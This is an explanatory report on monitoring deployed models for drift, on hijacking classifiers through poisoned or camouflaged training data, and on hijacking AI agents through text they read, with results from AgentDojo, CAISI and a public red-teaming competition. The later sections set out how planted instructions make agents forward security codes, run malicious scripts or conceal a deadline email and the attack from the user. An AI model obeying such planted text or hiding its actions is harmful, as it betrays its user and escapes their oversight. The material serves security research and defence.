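The ranking of detectors also depends on the model they monitor. On one artificial dataset, Iovine and colleagues scored DDM, ADWIN and a third detector on a measure that combines false alarms, delay and missed drifts. With one type of model, DDM came first despite missing 70% of the drifts, because it raised so few false alarms. It came last with another type. The KDD benchmark contains a similar reversal. On the electricity data, the F1 of the Page–Hinkley test was 0.02 with one model and 0.78 with another, yet the paper describes the rankings as largely stable. An operator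 would learn more from testing detectors on its own old records, with artificial changes added, than from published rankings.

Gradual drift was harder to detect than sudden drift in both benchmarks. Slow drift can go undetected if the reference period moves with the data. Suppose a model's error rate starts at 5.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the bank gets 10,000 labels a month. If DDM's rule compares each month with the one before, it would not be expected to raise an alarm even after two years, when the error rate has reached 7.5%. If the bank instead compared each month with the first, the alarm would come in the fifth month after that first month. But a fixed reference also leads to alarms about ordinary seasonal changes.

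### Comparing inputs without labels

If labels are late or missing, the operator can still check whether the inputs have changed. A two-sample test compares a reference sample with a recent one and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single numerical input, such as the amount of a payment. For every amount, it computes the share of payments at or below that amount in each sample. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. With n cases in each sample and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm when

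D > 1.36 × √(2/n)

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares an input's values in two samples by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With 1,000 cases per sample, the gap must exceed 6.1 percentage points to count as a change at the 5% significance level. Dolin and colleagues recommend this test for moderate sample sizes and the Anderson–Darling test for changes among rare, extreme values. Tests of one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs combine, for example if age and blood pressure become more closely related while each keeps its old distribution. For data with many inputs, Dolin and colleagues suggest maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole cases but requires the analyst to choose a suitable measure of similarity.

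The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, measures the size of a change instead of testing for one. The operator divides an input, or the model's score, into bins. If eᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i and aᵢ is the share of recent cases, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change that deserves investigation, and above 0.25 as a major one. These thresholds ignore sample size. With 10 bins and only 100 cases in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.18. The PSI is also undefined if a bin is empty, so operators merge bins or add a small number to each.

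The size of the PSI does not indicate how much accuracy a model has lost. When the share of patients aged 65 or over rose from 20% to 50% in the earlier example, the PSI for the two age groups was 0.42, far above the threshold for a major change, but accuracy fell only from 93% to 90%. When the fraudsters changed their method, the share of flagged payments fell from 6.7% to 6.1%, and the PSI for flagged and unflagged payments was only 0.0006, although missed frauds had quadrupled.

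### What no test on unlabelled inputs can detect

Suppose P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. A test on unlabelled data takes a sample of inputs and either raises an alarm or does not. Let A be the set of samples for which it raises an alarm.

1. If there has been no drift, the inputs come from P(X), and the test raises an alarm with the probability that a sample from P(X) falls in A.
2. If P(Y|X) has changed, the inputs still come from P(X), so the probability is the same.
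3. The test therefore raises an alarm equally often with and without drift.

A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% would detect this kind of drift 5% of the time, no better than a random alarm that ignored the data. More inputs or a better algorithm cannot help. Adding the model's predictions or confidence scores does not help, because a fixed model computes them from the same inputs. The proof also covers any pattern over time, as long as the whole sequence of inputs has the same distribution as before.

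In the KDD benchmark, ABCD(X), a detector that monitors only the inputs, scored an F1 of 0.98 at detecting a sudden rearrangement of the input columns but 0.00 at detecting swapped labels.

In practice, P(X) usually changes a little as well. A test may detect that change, but an operator cannot tell from the inputs alone whether the correct answers have changed too. To find out, the operator needs labels, an assumption that links changes in the inputs to errors, or outside information, such as news that the tax law has changed.

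### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right in 90% of the cases in which it is 90% confident, and likewise for other confidence levels, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. But concept drift can destroy calibration. In the earlier case where the chance of fraud for one type of payment fell from 95% to 70%, the model's confidence would still be 95%, so the estimated error rate for that type would be 5% when the true rate was 30%.

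Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models instead. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. **Training.** The final layer of the model, which turns its internal calculations into predictions, learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one.
2. **Calibration.** On familiar data kept out of training, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range. It measures how often each set disagrees with the model's main predictions and records the highest rate. Many repetitions on resampled data give the normal range of that figure.
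3. **Monitoring.** D3M repeats the calculation on new, unlabelled cases. It raises an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the values from calibration.

D3M is based on the idea that plausible models agree on familiar cases and diverge on cases that the training data do not settle. It can therefore avoid raising an alarm when the inputs change but the model still handles the new cases well. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on medical records and images, including on the task of predicting which hospital patients would die within 14 days. They report few false alarms on harmless shifts and a detection rate competitive with existing methods.

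Their mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Without such assumptions, these methods, like other tests that use no labels, can miss a change in how inputs relate to labels. For example, if the same symptoms come to indicate a different disease, the alternative models will still agree on the old diagnosis, which is now wrong.

Other methods estimate the effect of a shift by reproducing it in old, labelled data, so they have to assume what caused it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that existing methods typically assume either a change in the population or a fault in the data. In production both can happen at once, for instance if a hospital's patients get older while one of its sensors fails. A method that represents only one cause can then give an inaccurate estimate.

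A small number of labels can replace some of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predictions as stand-in labels for most cases, then corrects their bias with a few true labels. Suppose the stand-in labels give an error rate of 4% across 100,000 payments. They also give 4% on 500 payments that staff have checked, but the true rate on those 500 is 6%. Adding the difference of 2 percentage points raises the estimate for all the payments to 6%. The true labels must come from recent cases that resemble the rest, because the bias may have changed since older labels were collected.

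### Alarms about harmless changes

Tests on unlabelled data can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the model. With 100,000 payments in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm over a gap of only 0.6 percentage points. Few organisations' inputs stay that steady from month to month, so a large system will almost certainly show a statistically significant change, and the operator learns little from it.

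Testing many inputs at once produces more false alarms. If a model has 100 independent inputs and the operator tests each one at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator can expect about five false alarms per round even if nothing has changed, and the probability of at least one is 99.4%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 1,000 cases per sample, this raises the gap required for an alarm from 6.1 to 9.1 percentage points, so the operator will miss more real changes. Dolin and colleagues prefer methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, because these can adapt as new results come in.

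False alarms lead staff to stop responding to alarms. In their review, Leest and colleagues list this alert fatigue as one of three main problems practitioners report, and attribute it partly to thresholds set without knowledge of the field. They recommend adding context, which they define as any information beyond the model's inputs, predictions and labels. It may concern the outside world, such as the dates of a marketing campaign, or the technical system, such as error logs from a data feed. In the earlier example of the shop with fewer young visitors, such information would help staff decide whether to retrain the model.

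Context can also reveal changes that tests on unlabelled inputs cannot detect, because it comes from outside those inputs. The review organises methods but does not measure how many false alarms context prevents. The approach also assumes that somebody keeps the information up to date. If nobody records that a campaign has ended, the monitor may fail to flag a drop that now has another cause.

### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

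Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals treat monitoring as a series of formal statistical tests. The first tests look for a change in the data. If they find one, a second test checks whether it matters. M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest acceptable fall. The test compares two hypotheses:

- H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
- H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital has to decide in advance how large a fall would matter (τ), which reduces alarms about harmless changes. If the fall is significantly larger than τ, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether errors have moved from one kind of patient to another, which an average can hide.

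The proposal is a position paper about predictive models and includes no trial in a working hospital. It assumes that the cases within each period are independent and does not cover language models. Because the tests run in order, a change in P(Y|X) alone will never reach the second stage if the hospital has no labels at the first and looks only at inputs.

The choice of performance measure can matter more than the test. If the bank measured overall accuracy and set the threshold τ at one percentage point, the new fraud method would go undetected, because accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The same threshold would detect it if the bank measured the share of frauds caught, which fell by 30 points.

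The performance test in this form cannot show that a model still works, although Dolin and colleagues also say it is useful for this. With few labels, it will rarely find a significant fall in performance, however bad the model has become. To show that a model still works, a hospital should reverse the hypotheses and assume an unacceptable fall until the data rule one out. Drug trials do this when they aim to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one.

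All of these performance tests need recent labels. To save effort, Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the cases the model is least certain about, because it often gets these wrong. This approach would probably fail against the new fraud method, since the model passes those payments as low-risk. A random check does not depend on the model's predictions. Among 2,000 randomly chosen payments that the model had passed, the bank would expect to find about 4 frauds before the change and about 17 after it.

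## How a model is repurposed for someone else's task

Random checks of a model's decisions can reveal drift but would probably miss model hijacking, which adds a second task and leaves performance on the original one almost unchanged. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that models can be hijacked this way, but why anyone would do it in practice is less clear.

### The original attack

In Salem and colleagues' method, the attacker needs access to the training data but not to the model's design or parameters. This exposes model owners who collect data from many contributors, and routine retraining gives an attacker more chances.

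The attack works because an attacker can assign new meanings to a classifier's labels. Suppose an owner is training a model to sort photographs into ten categories, and the attacker wants it to read handwritten digits. The attacker pairs each digit with a category, for instance 7 with "horse", and adds pictures of 7s labelled "horse" to the training data. Once the model is in service, the attacker submits a picture of a 7, receives the answer "horse" and translates it back to 7.

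To avoid discovery, the attacker must preserve the model's accuracy on its original task and make the added data look ordinary, since anyone browsing the photographs would notice thousands of digits. Salem and colleagues therefore built a second neural network, the Camouflager, which merges each digit with an ordinary photograph. They trained it to produce images whose pixels closely match the photograph, but which a separate image-recognition model represents internally much as it represents the digit. After deployment, the attacker disguises each query in the same way. The hijacked models classified undisguised digits no better than chance, so an outsider who submitted one would not discover the hidden task.

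Salem and colleagues call this version the Chameleon attack. It works less well when the hidden and original images are both complex and resemble each other. For such cases they devised the Adverse Chameleon attack, which also pushes the disguised image's internal representation away from the original image's.

Model hijacking differs from both backdoors and sabotage through data poisoning. A backdoor ties a trigger to a chosen output, so the attacker knows the answer in advance. For example, the model might label every image with a white square in the corner "horse", whatever else the image shows. In a hijacked model, the answer depends on the content of the hidden image, so the attacker learns something from the answer. Salem and colleagues regard a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the hidden task is to give every triggered input the same label.

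### What the first experiments showed

The experiments used three standard image sets, which contained handwritten digits, small photographs in ten categories, and celebrity faces in eight categories based on make-up, smiling and whether the mouth is open. A hijacked photograph classifier classified 99% of the disguised digits correctly, and its accuracy on photographs was 89.2%, 0.5 percentage points below a clean model's. A hijacked face classifier classified 99.5% of the digits correctly, and its accuracy on faces rose slightly.

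Harder hidden tasks were less successful. The Adverse Chameleon attack achieved 73.7% on faces hidden in a photograph classifier and 58.6% on photographs hidden in a face classifier. Clean models trained for these tasks scored about 80% and 90%. The photograph classifier also lost 3.8 points on its original task, which an owner might notice. (One passage in the paper gives 56.8% instead of 58.6% and swaps the two tasks, but its later experiments support the pairing given here.)

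These results required a lot of poisoned data. Salem and colleagues added 40,000 disguised images to the 50,000 genuine photographs, so the attacker supplied 44% of the training set. For the digits, 10,000 images (17%) worked equally well. For the faces, cutting the disguised images to 20,000 reduced accuracy on the hidden task from 73.7% to 63.2%. Few contributors to a real dataset supply such a large share of it.

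Visible artefacts and mismatched labels can also reveal the disguise. The attacker pairs digits with photographs at random, so about nine in ten disguised images have a label that does not match what they appear to show. With 40,000 disguised images, about 40% of the training set would look mislabelled, and an owner who examined 20 random images would expect to find about eight such errors.

### Variants that tamper with training

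Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024), in *Vera Verto*, extended the attack to other kinds of data by hiding text tasks in image classifiers. They used BERT, a language model, to turn each sentence into numerical features, which another network blended into a photograph. After they added 5,000 such images to the training data, the classifiers could sort news articles into five topics with 94–95% accuracy and predict the star ratings of reviews with 65–68% accuracy. Dedicated language models were at most four percentage points more accurate. Accuracy on the original tasks fell by less than two points.

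However, the image classifier may contribute little to this result. The attacker first fine-tunes BERT, a language model, on the hidden task, and accuracy drops considerably without this step. BERT has therefore extracted much of the information needed for the hidden task before the image reaches the hijacked classifier.

In both attacks, the hidden task cannot have more categories than the original task. Salem and colleagues tried to get round this by sending each image twice, but accuracy fell below 30%. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the limit by assuming a more powerful attacker who controls the whole training process. This could be a contractor who trains the model, or someone who uploads a finished model to a marketplace such as Hugging Face. The attacker trains an extra layer that converts the model's output scores into answers to the hidden task, and keeps this layer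 when handing over the model. With this layer, a model with ten outputs can distinguish 43 kinds of traffic sign.

For most pairs of tasks, the hijacked models were more than 85% as accurate on the hidden task as a model trained only for it. In the weakest cases, including a digit reader hijacked to recognize traffic signs, they were just over 60% as accurate. The hijacked models kept about 98% or more of their accuracy on their original tasks.

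In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a variant that uses dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a small synthetic one from which a model can learn almost as much. The attacker hides the second task in a distilled dataset and publishes it for download. They report that 50 images per category are enough. This small number is less remarkable because the victim adapts an existing model using only these images, so the attacker supplies all of the data used at that stage.

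### Variants that leave training alone

Researchers repurposed models before the term "model hijacking" was in use. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein made an unaltered classifier perform an attacker's task by embedding the image for that task in a larger, specially computed image. According to Salem and colleagues, this attack requires detailed knowledge of the model, and the owner can block it fairly easily once the surrounding image is known, because every query uses the same one.

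In *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) returned to altering queries. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to some of them, each trains it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server averages these changes. Salem and colleagues had called federated learning a natural target for their attack because outsiders contribute directly to training. But when Li and colleagues poisoned one participant's contribution, the hidden task largely disappeared over the next 50 rounds as the server averaged in honest contributions. The final models got only 5–22% of the hidden cases right.

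In the method that worked, the malicious participant sends only honest updates. The participant uses its own copy of the model to compute a pattern of pixels, called a cloak, for each category of the hidden task. The best result was 92.75% accuracy at recognizing digits with a photograph classifier. The original task was unaffected because the attacker had not changed the model. A smaller type of model classified only 51% of traffic signs correctly.

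*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) goes further by altering neither the model nor the queries. The attacker takes at least one labelled example for each category of the hidden task, runs these examples through the model and records the output scores or, with deeper access, the internal features. Each new case then gets the label of the example with the most similar scores or features. Because this comparison takes place outside the model, the hidden task can have any number of categories.

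Ghorbel and colleagues used models trained to recognise emotions to identify people. With the two most vulnerable models, the attack identified the right person among 40 people in more than 60% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing, although a later table in the paper gives 56% and 48%. A model trained only to detect pneumonia distinguished viral from bacterial cases with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack hardly worked on other tasks, such as identifying gender with models trained to estimate age, which were correct in only 55–63% of cases.

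The SnatchML attack could even use a network with random, untrained parameters. Some of the information therefore comes from the images themselves, which a network can keep distinguishable without having learned anything about them. This makes the attack hard to prevent, but it also makes "hijacking" a loose term for it, because the attacker does part of the classification and the model behaves as its owner intended.

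### Who would bother?

Researchers usually suggest that an attacker might want to put the blame for an illicit service on the model's owner, or use the owner's computing power for free.

Free computing is a weak motive for hijacking a model. Salem and colleagues cite Google's prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour for hosting a model in Europe, so an attacker would save between about $80 and $1,760 for a month of continuous use. The attacker would have to collect labelled data for the hidden task, train a disguising network, get thousands of images into someone else's training set and accept a less accurate result. With the same labelled data, they could instead adapt a free public model, and classifiers of the size used in these experiments run on an ordinary laptop.

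The variants are even less worthwhile for the attacker. In *Vera Verto*, the attacker has to run a language model to prepare each query. In the federated attack, the attacker does not know in advance which cloak fits a new image and has to try them all, so classifying one image among nine digits takes nine queries. The attacker also already has a nearly identical copy of the model and could run that instead. Someone who wants free use of a general language model can often ask a public chatbot to do the task.

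A more plausible motive is to get the model's owner blamed, since the attacker then gains from the owner's embarrassment rather than from the computing. Zhang and colleagues argue that even low accuracy could be enough, because a single successful use might make the owner accountable. Their experiments cannot test this claim, which concerns law and reputation.

Framing a model's owner would also be difficult. Somebody would have to reveal the hidden service, and in Salem and colleagues' attack, demonstrating it requires both the disguising network and the key that translates the labels. An investigator would want to know who made them. SnatchML weakens the accusation further, because if outsiders can repurpose a clean model, or even an untrained one, a model's ability to perform an illicit task is poor evidence that its owner intended it.

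None of these papers reports a case outside the laboratory. Ghorbel and colleagues ran their attack on Amazon's cloud service, but only against their own models. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that no one hijacks models for free computing, because a successful attacker would stay hidden. It would be stronger evidence that no one hijacks them to frame their owners, because framing harms the owner only once it becomes public.

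Ghorbel and colleagues also describe how the organisation that runs a model could repurpose it. A company could install an approved emotion-recognition model on its cameras and secretly use its outputs to track members of a minority. An inspector would find an unaltered model from a reputable supplier. This is misuse rather than hijacking, because no outsider is involved, but the motive is easier to understand, since the company gains a way to hide what it is doing. It would still need reference photographs and a program to compare them, which an inspector could look for. Ghorbel and colleagues conclude that rules such as the EU AI Act cannot rely only on the task a developer trained a model for.

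### Defences that researchers have tested

The table shows how several defences affected accuracy on the hidden and original tasks. A good defence would reduce accuracy on the hidden task to chance without changing accuracy on the original task.

| Defence | Tested by | Hidden task | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from every image | Salem and colleagues | 99% → 11% | Down 37 points |
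| Rejecting suspicious images, strict setting | Li and colleagues | 93% → 12% | 88% → 57% |
| Rejecting suspicious images, lenient setting | Li and colleagues | 93% → 89% | 88% → 86% |
| Looking for sets of cloaked queries | Li and colleagues | 93% → 12% | Unchanged |
| Smaller model, attacker sees output scores | Ghorbel and colleagues | 76% → 54% | 85% → 85% |
| Smaller model, attacker sees internal features | Ghorbel and colleagues | 79% → 76% | 85% → 85% |
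| Training the model to unlearn the hidden task | Ghorbel and colleagues | 29% → 33% | 94% → 67% |

Filtering the images stops the attack only at settings that ruin the model for its owner. Salem and colleagues also considered rejecting images based on the model's uncertainty, but the uncertainty for clean and disguised images overlapped too much. The search for sets of cloaked queries looks much better in the table. It relies on all but one of an attacker's cloaks leading to the same answer. However, the test assumed that the owner could examine all the cloaked versions of an image together, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could send them at different times, mixed in with ordinary queries.

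A smaller model has less spare capacity to learn tasks its owner did not intend. In the pneumonia example shown in the table, shrinking the model helped when the attacker could see only the output scores. The hidden task's accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, with little loss of performance on the original task. But shrinking the model barely helped against an attacker with access to the internal features, and for another type of model it made the attack on the output scores slightly more accurate.

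Evidence from attacks on training is also mixed on whether smaller models are harder to hijack. In experiments by He and colleagues, a larger model was better at some difficult hidden tasks. Zhang and colleagues had expected hijacking to depend on spare capacity, but their attack still worked well on a simple network that scored only 53% on its original task. Using a smaller model is worthwhile if it doesn't reduce accuracy, but an owner should not rely on it to prevent hijacking.

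Unlearning requires the owner to guess the hidden task in advance. In the table, the owner used it to try to stop an emotion-recognition model from identifying people. It protected against one of the two known methods, in which an attacker trains a separate network on the model's outputs. That network's accuracy fell from 84% to 12%. But the other method, SnatchML, identified people slightly more often than before, and the emotion model lost 27 points, which is a large loss for partial protection.

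### Checking data, contributions and queries

Owners can use less demanding measures based on what each attack requires. The attacker has to get data into the training set in Salem and colleagues' attack, carry out the training in He and colleagues' attack, and persuade the owner to download a dataset in Shi and colleagues' attack. An owner who records where data and models come from, and limits how much any one source can supply, makes all three attacks harder. The owner then has to maintain those records and give up some free material. Provenance records do not show that the data are clean, since a known supplier can be dishonest or have been deceived.

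Inspecting a random sample of labels would help fill that gap. It should reveal the original attack quickly, but *Vera Verto* needs fewer disguised images. With 5,000 of them among 50,000 genuine ones, about 8% of the training set would look mislabelled, so the owner would have to examine perhaps a hundred images to see a pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers could choose ambiguous photographs to make the mismatch less obvious. A distilled dataset is even harder to inspect, because its images are synthetic and an owner may expect them to look strange.

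In federated learning, the server can screen contributions for changes that differ from the rest or reduce accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, poisoned contributions visibly reduced accuracy but rarely produced a working hijack. The attack that did work involved only honest contributions, which screening cannot distinguish from those of other participants.

Owners can also have the model return only the winning label instead of scores for every category. SnatchML, when used from outside, and the attack by He and colleagues both depend on those scores, so this should block them as described. It would not affect the original Chameleon attack, which uses only the label, and some legitimate users would lose information about how confident the model is. A cap on the number of queries would make free computing less attractive, particularly for an attacker who needs nine queries per answer,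 but it would do little against framing, which may need only a few.

*UniReFP* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which someone copies a vision model and replaces its final part for another task. It proposes a fingerprint, a test that lets the owner recognise the altered copy as their own. This could help prove theft, but it would not detect hijacking of the original service.

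## How an AI agent is hijacked through what it reads

Hijacking an AI agent takes much less effort than hijacking a classifier. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, such as the title of a bug report in Cline's case, and doesn't need access to the model or its training data.

### Instructions and data in one text

An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that connects the model to tools. The software gives the model a single text containing the developer's instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request. The model continues this text with either an answer or a tool call, which is a short formatted command, such as one to open the inbox. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer for the user.

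This loop puts outside data and trusted instructions into one input. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models work directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. CAISI describes this as a new version of an old security problem. Programmers largely solved it for databases by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never executes what a customer typed into a form, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

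Developers mark where each part of the text begins and train models to prioritise instructions from the developer and user over text from tools. But models learn this priority from examples, much as a classifier learns to recognise fraud. They apply it correctly to most inputs but can fail on one that differs from the training examples.

A rule against acting on any outside text would prevent agents from doing many useful tasks. One task in *AgentDojo* is to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent must take the amount and account number from a document that someone else wrote. If the file also contains an instruction to send a second payment to another account, the agent should ignore it, but that instruction can look much like the bill's real payment details.

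The attacker in a hijacking is a third party, and the user may be the victim. For this reason, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) treats hijacking as a separate problem from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model past its own safeguards.

### How one email leads to an unwanted action

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a scenario with an email assistant. A successful attack goes as follows:

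1. **The email arrives.** An attacker sends the user what looks like a marketing email. It needs no virus or suspicious link, so a spam filter may have little reason to block it. Part of the text is meant for the user's AI assistant.
2. **The user makes a request.** The user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails.
3. **The agent reads the inbox.** The model outputs a call to the email tool, and the software adds the emails to the model's text. One of them is about an important deadline, and another is the attacker's.
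4. **The model follows the planted instruction.** It outputs a call that marks the deadline email as read. The software carries this out, because the call is valid and the agent has permission to manage the inbox.
5. **The agent reports back.** The planted text also asked it to leave the deadline out, so the user receives an ordinary-looking summary without it.

The attacker did not need to log in to the user's account, because the agent already had the necessary permissions. A log of tool calls would record what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

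### The CAISI experiment

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to measure how often such attacks succeed. It simulates four environments: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack (chat messages and web pages), Travel (bookings) and Banking. Each environment has user tasks and attacker's tasks, and the benchmark tests every combination of the two. Workspace originally had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker's tasks, or 240 combinations, and the four environments together had 629.

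An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues check this with a conventional program that examines the simulated accounts, rather than with a language model, because the planted text might hijack that model too.

CAISI used AgentDojo to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It first corrected errors in the scenarios and added attacker tasks with more serious consequences, such as running a program from an unknown website or sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger. It published these changes in *AgentDojo-Inspect* under its former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

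Attacks written for this model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The testers developed the attacks on a random sample of Workspace tasks and measured their success on the rest, so the 81% does not come from fitting the attacks to the test cases. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, so real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the system.

CAISI also looked separately at five attacker's tasks:

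- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a stranger a two-factor authentication code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

The average success rate was 57%, but this is a poor measure of risk because it gives the same weight to tasks that differed widely. The malicious script often succeeded, and it is dangerous because it can enable further attacks. File theft seldom succeeded, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because it would do much more damage than a harmless email.

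### What 25 attempts show

A language model's output can vary from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may work later. Even so, the rise from 57% to 80% over CAISI's 25 attempts is smaller than simple probability would suggest. If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

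If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.57, the chance of at least one success in 5 attempts is 98.5%. The chance that 25 attempts would all fail is less than one in a billion.

The measured 80% shows that the chance of success varied from case to case. The table compares three ways to get an average of 57% on the first attempt.

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
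| Every case has a 57% chance | 57% | Almost 100% |
| 57% of cases always succeed and the rest never do | 57% | 57% |
| 80% of cases have a 71% chance and the rest have none | 57% | 80% |

The third assumption matches CAISI's result, but other mixtures would too. All of them must include a good number of cases in which the attack almost never works, because even a 10% chance per attempt gives a 93% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts.

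So testing each case once understates the risk when an attacker can try again, and applying the formula to the average overstates it. An attacker can easily make many attempts on an agent that reads all incoming email. The remaining 20% is not safe either, because CAISI repeated the same attacks, and a real attacker could switch to a different one.

### A competition against 13 models

A few testers can devise only a limited number of attacks, so Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to hijack agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses. In an earlier competition described by the UK AI Security Institute,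 nearly all of the 22 agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

Attackers' success rate in Gray Swan's competition ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed the competition and advised on its design, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

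These percentages make the models look safer than they were because they are rates per attempt, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Participants eventually hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Second, most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those cases. This scoring leaves out unconcealed attacks that still do harm, such as a fraudulent payment that the user notices an hour later, after the money is lost.

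Other features of the competition made hijacking easier than it would usually be. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker might have to guess which tools an agent has. The organisers also asked for the vendors' external filters to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but more skilled or persistent attackers could exceed these rates.

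Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping (4.8% of attempts) than against agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have looked more like the data used in safety training.

More capable models were not reliably safer. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task. In the competition, attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge, but there were so few models that this could have been chance. The developer's training methods appeared to matter more than capability.

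After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Transfer in the opposite direction was rare, and none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can hijack a strong model may therefore be able to use the same text against many weaker ones without knowing which model a given agent runs on.

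One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which all presented the situation to the model as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the way developers train models to follow instructions leaves many of them with the same weakness. But attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

### Success rates in late 2026

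Reports on newer models give attack success rates from 0% to 99%, depending mainly on whether the attack adapts to the model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests one fixed message on Beam, the company's own model, and ten others. In Reflection's version of AgentDojo, Beam carried out the attacker's task in 3.1% of 949 runs. The rate was 0.1% or less for three other models with publicly available weights (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) but 43.4% for Inkling 1T.

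Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an adaptive attack instead. A group of AI agents proposed attacks, saw how the target responded, shared notes and tried again, up to 320 times per scenario. A scenario counted as hijacked if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the results for the strongest attacker, a group of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target model | Fixed attack (Reflection) | Adaptive attack, 150 attempts (Kurakin and colleagues) | Adaptive attack, up to 320 attempts (Kurakin and colleagues) |
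|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not tested | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 13% | 34% |

The two tests also differ in what the attacks aimed to do. Reflection's attacks had harmful aims, such as forwarding a security code, while Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless aims unrelated to the user's request. In their example, a user books a tutoring session and the agent also records a blood pressure reading that the attacker made up. They wanted to measure whether a model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. They also note that harmless steps can combine to cause harm, as when the routine tasks of listing, encrypting and deleting files together amount to a ransomware attack. Even so, a model that records a false reading might refuse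 to send money to a stranger, so their success rates probably overstate how often openly harmful attacks would succeed.

The researchers also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left these defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used a weaker attacker. It succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing public attack tool succeeded in 2. The much lower success rate could be due to the defences, the weaker attacker, the smaller number of attempts or the more harmful aims, and the test cannot separate these causes.

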